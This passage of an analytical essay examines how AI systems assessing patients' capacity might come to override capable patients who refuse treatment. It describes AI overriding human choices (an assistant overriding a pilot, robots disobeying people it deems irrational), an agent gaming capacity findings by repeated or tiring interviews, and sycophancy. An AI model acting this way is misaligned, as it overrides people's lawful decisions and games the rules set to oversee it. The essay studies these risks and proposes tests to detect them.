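Dialysis scores much higher, and would still score higher, with a total of 52, if it left her only two possible outcomes a week. Her wish to be at home with her dog does not affect the calculation. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) calls empowerment "a measure of possibility, not actual reward". The AI would favor her refusal only if treatment took away nearly all her options, for instance by keeping her sedated.

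This objective is attractive because the AI does not have to guess what people want. In *AvE*, Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) simulated a person boxed in by four heavy blocks and an assistant that could move them. When the assistant tried to infer the person's goal from a short list that left out the real one, the person reached the goal in 55% of trials, and the assistant sometimes pushed a block onto the goal. When the assistant maximized the number of places the person could reach, the person succeeded every time, though more slowly.

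The same study also trained an assistant to help people land a simulated spacecraft. Stephen Zhao, commenting on the online essay *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, points out that when the researchers gave empowerment too much weight, the assistant tended to override the pilot and hover, because landing would have reduced the pilot's options. The essay's author replied that hovering is best only over a short period, since a craft with limited fuel eventually has to land. That is a fair reply about spacecraft, but a longer view makes the AI more likely to override Mrs. Pickering's refusal, because the further ahead it looks, the more options it counts as lost if she dies.

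Another commenter, JenniferRM, asked what such an AI would do if she decided to die after living a full life for 500 years. The author answered that an AI working only for her empowerment "would not want you to ever give up", and later argued that preventing suicide is the right result. In the author's example, a cosmic ray gives a happy man a brain tumor that makes him suicidal. His earlier self would have wanted someone to stop him, and he would probably accept a cure. Zhao objected that euthanasia is legal in several countries and sometimes the moral choice.

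The example fits a patient whose wish to die comes from a curable illness. The essay extends it to everyone by assuming that suicidal thinking comes from suffering, and that nearly everyone would rather be rid of the suffering than die. But doctors could not cure Ms B or Mrs. Pickering. Although the essay is about suicide, not refusing treatment, its reasoning shows how a person defending the goal of keeping people alive can come to see every wish to die as a symptom.

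### Two ways to count a death

Whether a protective AI can ever accept a capable patient's refusal depends on which deaths it counts as losses. As before, p is the probability that the patient is capable, D is the loss from a death and V is the wrong of overriding a capable patient.

An error-averse agent counts a death as a loss only if the patient lacked decision-making capacity. It honors a refusal when p is above D / (D + V), the same threshold worked out earlier for doctors.

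A death-averse agent counts every death as a loss. Honoring the refusal costs D however capable the patient is, while overriding it still has an expected cost of pV. The agent therefore honors a refusal only when:

pV > D, or p > D / V

Since p cannot be more than 1, this never happens if D is at least as large as V.

| Loss from a death | Error-averse agent honors the refusal if p is above | Death-averse agent honors the refusal if p is above |
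|---|---|---|
| D = 0.5V | 33% | 50% |
| D = 0.9V | 47% | 90% |
| D = V | 50% | Never |
| D = 9V | 90% | Never |

When D = 9V, Mrs. Pickering's 93% chance of being capable is enough for the error-averse agent to respect her refusal. The death-averse agent would override her even if her capacity were certain, because it would weigh a loss of 9V against a wrong of V.

The simple empowerment-maximizing AI is death-averse. In the example above, her refusal means a loss of 144 units. If the AI counts the lost choice between dialysis and no dialysis as one bit for one week, overriding her means a loss of one unit, so D is 144 times V.

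A hospital could also create a death-averse agent by accident. If it rewarded an AI for lowering the death rate, Mrs. Pickering's death would count the same as the death of a delirious man who pulled off his oxygen mask. Tests on delirious patients would not reveal the problem, because an error-averse agent would override their refusals too. The hospital would have to test the AI on clearly capable patients who refused treatment.

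### When only incapacity permits an override

A death-averse agent that could treat any patient it chose would have no reason to misjudge capacity, because it would override capable and incapable patients alike. It gains a reason when its developers add the legal rule that it may override only patients who lack capacity. The agent then counts a finding of capacity as a loss of D, which it can avoid by finding incapacity.

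Its developers could penalize false findings. Let F be the penalty when a reviewer detects one, and q the chance of detection. The agent still does better by finding incapacity whenever:

D > p(V + qF)

If D = 9V, there is a 93% chance that Mrs. Pickering is capable, and a false finding has a one in ten chance of being detected, the penalty F would have to be about 87V before an honest finding became the AI's better option. Reviewers would also struggle to detect false findings, because no later event shows whether a patient had capacity.

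The agent could find more patients incapable without lying. It could include more facts in the interview, ask about them when the patient was tired, or treat small contradictions as failures. It could also keep reassessing a patient who passed and stop at the first failure. If capable patients have a one in ten chance of failing each interview and the results are independent, 41% of them will fail at least one of five interviews.

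This pressure follows mathematically from the agent's objective and the rule. We can only conjecture that a real AI system would respond to it, because training does not reliably produce a system that maximizes one fixed quantity. People can feel a similar pressure. One psychiatrist suspected a team of hoping that its young patient lacked capacity.

Developers could reduce the pressure to find incapacity by having one system judge the patient's abilities from the interview and leaving a clinician to decide what follows. The system would not be rewarded or penalized for whether the patient lived. Making the agent error-averse would also help, because it would incur no penalty for honoring a capable patient's refusal.

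### Reading disagreement as irrationality

An AI that doesn't count every death as a loss could still come to treat refusal as incapacity if it concluded that anyone who disagrees with it must be reasoning badly. Two models of when a robot should obey a person show how this might begin.

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot that can act at once, wait for a person's approval or switch itself off. The robot aims to do what is best for the person but is unsure what that is. If the person is perfectly rational, waiting is never worse than acting, because the person will stop the robot only when the action would be bad for them. But a robot that is certain what is best should wait only if the person is perfectly rational.

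Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate the exception with a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car's task is clear and the toddler is a poor judge of its driving, so giving the child an off switch would be irresponsible. They add that this would not apply to an adult with a physical disability, whose reasoning is not limited in that way.

In medicine, the exception can quickly spread to adults. Suppose an AI thinks a treatment has a 90% chance of helping a patient by 10 points and a 10% chance of harming them by 10 points.

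- If the AI has the patient treated without asking, the expected value is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 8.
- If it asks a patient who never makes mistakes, the expected value is 0.9 × 10 = 9.
- If it asks a patient who gives the wrong answer 20% of the time, the expected value is 0.8 × 9 − 0.2 × 1 = 7.

With equal stakes on both sides, asking is better only if the patient is less likely to be wrong than the AI. An AI that is 99% confident would defer only to patients who are wrong less than 1% of the time, which would exclude most ordinary adults. In the game, an action has the same value whether or not the person approved it, so the game represents neither V nor the right to decide unwisely.

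Uncertainty makes the robot more willing to defer. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves, in a related model, that if the person is not fully rational, the robot will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain. But Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also show that a robot with more uncertainty than the evidence warrants is less useful, so developers have a reason to limit that uncertainty.

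Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, studied a robot that learns what a person values from a series of orders. They proved that the best possible robot always obeys only if the person is rational. If people sometimes make mistakes, the robot can serve them better by sometimes disobeying. Milli and colleagues also proved that such a robot never follows an order that no set of values in its model could justify.

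Suppose the robot's model includes only two patient values, longer life and less pain, and predicts that dialysis would give Mrs. Pickering both. No combination of those values would justify her refusal, so the robot would never honor it, however often she explained about her dog. In simulations, Milli and colleagues found that robots disobeyed too often when their models left out things people cared about, and obeyed too often when their models included irrelevant things. They recommend the richer model, along with a check in which the robot obeys for a while and records how often its model can explain the orders. If the model often fails, the robot should keep obeying. Developers could run a similar check using the recorded reasons of patients whose capacity nobody disputes.

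Neither model includes the last step, in which the robot lowers its estimate of someone's rationality because they disagreed. A short calculation shows how that could happen. Suppose an AI initially estimates that nine in ten patients are careful and choose wrongly 5% of the time, while the tenth chooses wrongly half the time. A patient then refuses a treatment.

| How sure the AI is that the treatment is right | Chance that the patient is a coin-tosser, before the refusal | After the refusal |
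|---|---|---|
| 70% | 10% | 15% |
| 99% | 10% | 48% |

The two rows describe the same patient and the same refusal, and differ only in how confident the AI is. That confidence may be misplaced. Sudiksha Thirumalesh's doctors were confident about how long she had to live, though they had already been wrong twice.

The results about obedience are therefore proved in models, but it is conjecture that an AI would judge a patient incapable because she disagreed with it. An AI could avoid much of this danger by assessing the patient's answers before learning her choice. If those answers showed that she was careful, her refusal would be evidence about the treatment's value to her.

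### Learning from records of people who refused

An AI trained on hospital records could learn to link refusal with incapacity even if every assessment in those records was correct. Staff seldom assess patients who accept treatment, so incapacity among those patients rarely appears in the records.

In the invented hospital described earlier, 46% of patients who refuse treatment and 28% of those who accept it lack capacity. Suppose staff correctly assess everyone who refuses but only a random 5% of those who accept, and the database lists everyone else as having capacity. The database will then show incapacity in 46% of patients who refuse and about 1% of those who accept. The true odds of incapacity are 2.25 times as high for patients who refuse as for those who accept, but in the database they are about 61 times as high.

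Developers could correct this distortion by recording "not assessed" as a separate category and training only on the assessed patients. That works here because the 5% is a random sample. In practice, staff choose whom to assess, and may pick only the consenting patients who seem most confused or the refusing patients who worry them most. Training on these records would then bias the AI in ways that are harder to correct.

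In the London audit, disagreement was associated with findings of incapacity, and many notes gave no legal grounds. An AI trained on such notes would have little besides the refusal to learn from. But no published study appears to have trained an AI on such records and tested what it learned, so it is still conjecture that an AI would come to treat refusal as incapacity.

Large language models learn from many sources besides hospital notes, including court judgments and ethics articles. Those sources also concentrate on patients who refused, but many of the best-known judgments, such as those about Ms B, C and Candura, upheld the refusal. A model trained mainly on such judgments might lean toward finding capacity. The direction of the bias therefore depends on the training data, and nobody should assume it without testing the model.

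### Fear of lawsuits

A developer risks more from a death than from an unnecessary recommendation to see a doctor. OpenAI has faced lawsuits claiming that ChatGPT encouraged self-harm, according to ITPro's *What Anthropic's constitution changes mean for the future of Claude*. A capable patient whose refusal an AI helped to override might also sue, but Ms B won only a small sum after months of unlawful treatment.

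Developers have good reasons to watch for suicidal users. Anthropic runs a classifier, a small AI model that scans conversations on Claude.ai for signs of suicide or self-harm risk, so that it can direct users to professional support. But a message from a patient like Mrs. Pickering, such as "I've decided to stop dialysis, and I know I'll die," may look similar to a suicidal one. A system that treats both as a crisis applies Kelley's view that refusing life-saving treatment is suicidal.

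Training on such cases could also affect how a model behaves elsewhere. In *Claude's Constitution*, the document Anthropic uses to shape its Claude models, Askell and Carlsmith discuss a rule to always recommend professional help in emotional conversations. They worry that a model trained to follow the rule even when doing so does not help the user could learn to care more about "covering myself" than about the person. Such a model might prefer a finding of incapacity because it makes someone else responsible.

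The lawsuits and safeguards exist, but their effect on judgments of capacity is conjecture. A developer worried about liability might also stop its system from giving any opinion on capacity. The system would then make no false findings, but it would give less help to a patient who wanted to explain her refusal.

### Forces in the other direction

Training to please users could make an AI too ready to accept a refusal. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with AI assistants, warns that systems optimized for short-term user satisfaction may undermine people's long-term empowerment. The Integrity Institute's *Claude’s AI Constitution Series* describes a 2026 experiment in which people found flattering answers more trustworthy and were more likely to return to the AI that gave them. If the invented man with schizophrenia told a chatbot trained to please that the dialysis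 machine would let the hospital control him, it might praise his caution, even though he wants to live.

The effect depends on who is using the system. If a doctor describes the case and hints that the patient must be confused, a system trained to please its users will tend to agree. The same training could lead an app for patients to wrongly find capacity and hospital software to wrongly find incapacity.

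In their published commitments, AI developers favor letting people decide. Askell and Carlsmith want Claude to treat users as "intelligent adults who are capable of determining what is good for them". They count both excessive caution and harm as real problems. In a 2026 explanation of its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, OpenAI also says it values human autonomy. An earlier OpenAI announcement describes a part of the Model Spec that balances users' autonomy with precautions against harm.

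These commitments are useful because outsiders can hold the companies to them, but they don't settle whether a particular patient has capacity. The phrase "capable of determining what is good for them" assumes what a capacity assessment has to establish. OpenAI also lists preventing serious harm and maintaining its "license to operate" among its goals, and both could count against honoring a fatal refusal. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may not always behave as the constitution intends, and the models that Chandak and colleagues tested gave autonomy less weight than physicians did as a group.

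Another approach is to make the person's choice part of the AI's objective. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) measures a person's power by the goals they can attain. Someone who can attain any one of k goals with certainty has log₂ k bits of power. Mrs. Pickering has 1 bit of power over her treatment if she can choose between dying at home and living on dialysis, and 0 bits if the hospital will dialyze her whatever she says.

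Heitzig and Potham prove that, in a simple model, an AI with this objective asks people to confirm an irreversible order and then obeys. If people give the wrong order 10% of the time and the AI discounts delayed goals only slightly, it asks once. This is close to what a good clinician does with a fatal refusal. However, they assume that the AI commits itself in advance to obeying and gives no weight to the person's power afterwards. The main argument for overriding Mrs. Pickering is that she would otherwise lose all her later power.

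They consider an AI that does value later power when they discuss self-harm. They expect, without proving it, that such an AI would give people the means to harm themselves only if it thought those people probably wouldn't use them. An AI that reasoned this way about treatment would give patients the right to refuse only while it expected them to accept.

In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) built an assistant that suggests code as a programmer types and is meant to leave important choices to the programmer. They trained it to complete text that a language model can easily predict and to stop where the programmer's next step becomes hard to predict. In a study, 18 participants preferred it to a standard assistant 78% of the time, and it made 38% fewer suggestions.

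The result shows that developers can train an AI to step back, at least in programming, where nobody's life is at stake. But a medical choice can matter even when most patients' answers are predictable. If nearly all patients with kidney failure accept dialysis, an assistant trained this way might treat consent as routine and fill it in without asking. Mrs. Pickering needs the assistant to stop at that decision because her answer is unusual.

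Developers could also set V higher than D. At V = 1.2D, even a death-averse agent would honor refusals from patients with more than an 83% chance of being capable. That only works if V exceeds D in every case, including that of a 20-year-old who could lose sixty years of life. An error-averse objective is more dependable because it never counts a capable patient's death as a loss.

### Reversing only the choice

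Researchers could test whether an AI treats refusal as incapacity by giving it pairs of interview transcripts that are identical except for the patient's decision. The AI would estimate the probability that each patient has capacity and then give a finding. If it often finds that the patient who accepts treatment has capacity and the matching patient who refuses does not, the decision is affecting its findings.

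Mrs. Pickering's usual reasons support refusing dialysis, so changing only her last answer in the transcript to "yes" would make her seem unable to reason. She would need reasons that could support either decision, such as "I hate hospitals, but I'd like to see another spring. I've thought about both for a week, and I know which matters more to me." Some pairs of transcripts should also describe patients who clearly lack an ability, because otherwise an AI that judged every patient capable would get a perfect score.

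Researchers should give the AI each transcript several times, because its answers may vary by chance. Suppose they test 200 pairs of transcripts, with the patient accepting treatment in one and refusing it in the other. In 30 pairs, the AI finds capacity only when the patient accepts, and in four, only when she refuses. The difference of 26 pairs, or 13 percentage points, measures how much refusal counts against patients.

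The test should also vary the doctors' recommendation. An AI that favors survival and an AI that sides with doctors will reach the same findings as long as the doctors recommend treatment. They will differ in cases like Thirumalesh's, where the patient wanted to continue treatment and the doctors wanted to stop it. The table shows what an extreme version of each would find.

| Patient's choice | Doctors recommend | AI that favors survival | AI that sides with doctors |
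|---|---|---|---|
| Dialysis | Dialysis | Capacity | Capacity |
| No dialysis | Dialysis | Incapacity | Incapacity |
| Dialysis | No dialysis | Capacity | Incapacity |
| No dialysis | No dialysis | Incapacity | Capacity |

A critic could object that a refusal should sometimes change the estimate of a patient's capacity, because a rational assessor may treat it as weak evidence of incapacity. In the invented hospital, a refusal lowered the chance of capacity from 92% to 85% for a patient who had passed a short assessment.

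The objection limits how much a refusal can reasonably change an AI's estimate that a patient has capacity. If the estimate fell from 92% to 40%, the odds of capacity would drop by a factor of about 17. That would be justified only if, among patients who gave the same answers, incapable ones refused about 17 times as often as capable ones. The justified change should usually be smaller after a full interview than after a short assessment, because the patient's answers already provide much of the information that the refusal would give only indirectly.

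Asking the AI for both a probability of capacity and a finding shows why its judgment changes. If the probability stays at 92% but the finding changes, the AI is applying a higher standard to the refusal. If the probability falls sharply, the AI is treating the refusal as a sign of incapacity. If it does both, it may be counting the refusal twice, as human assessors can.
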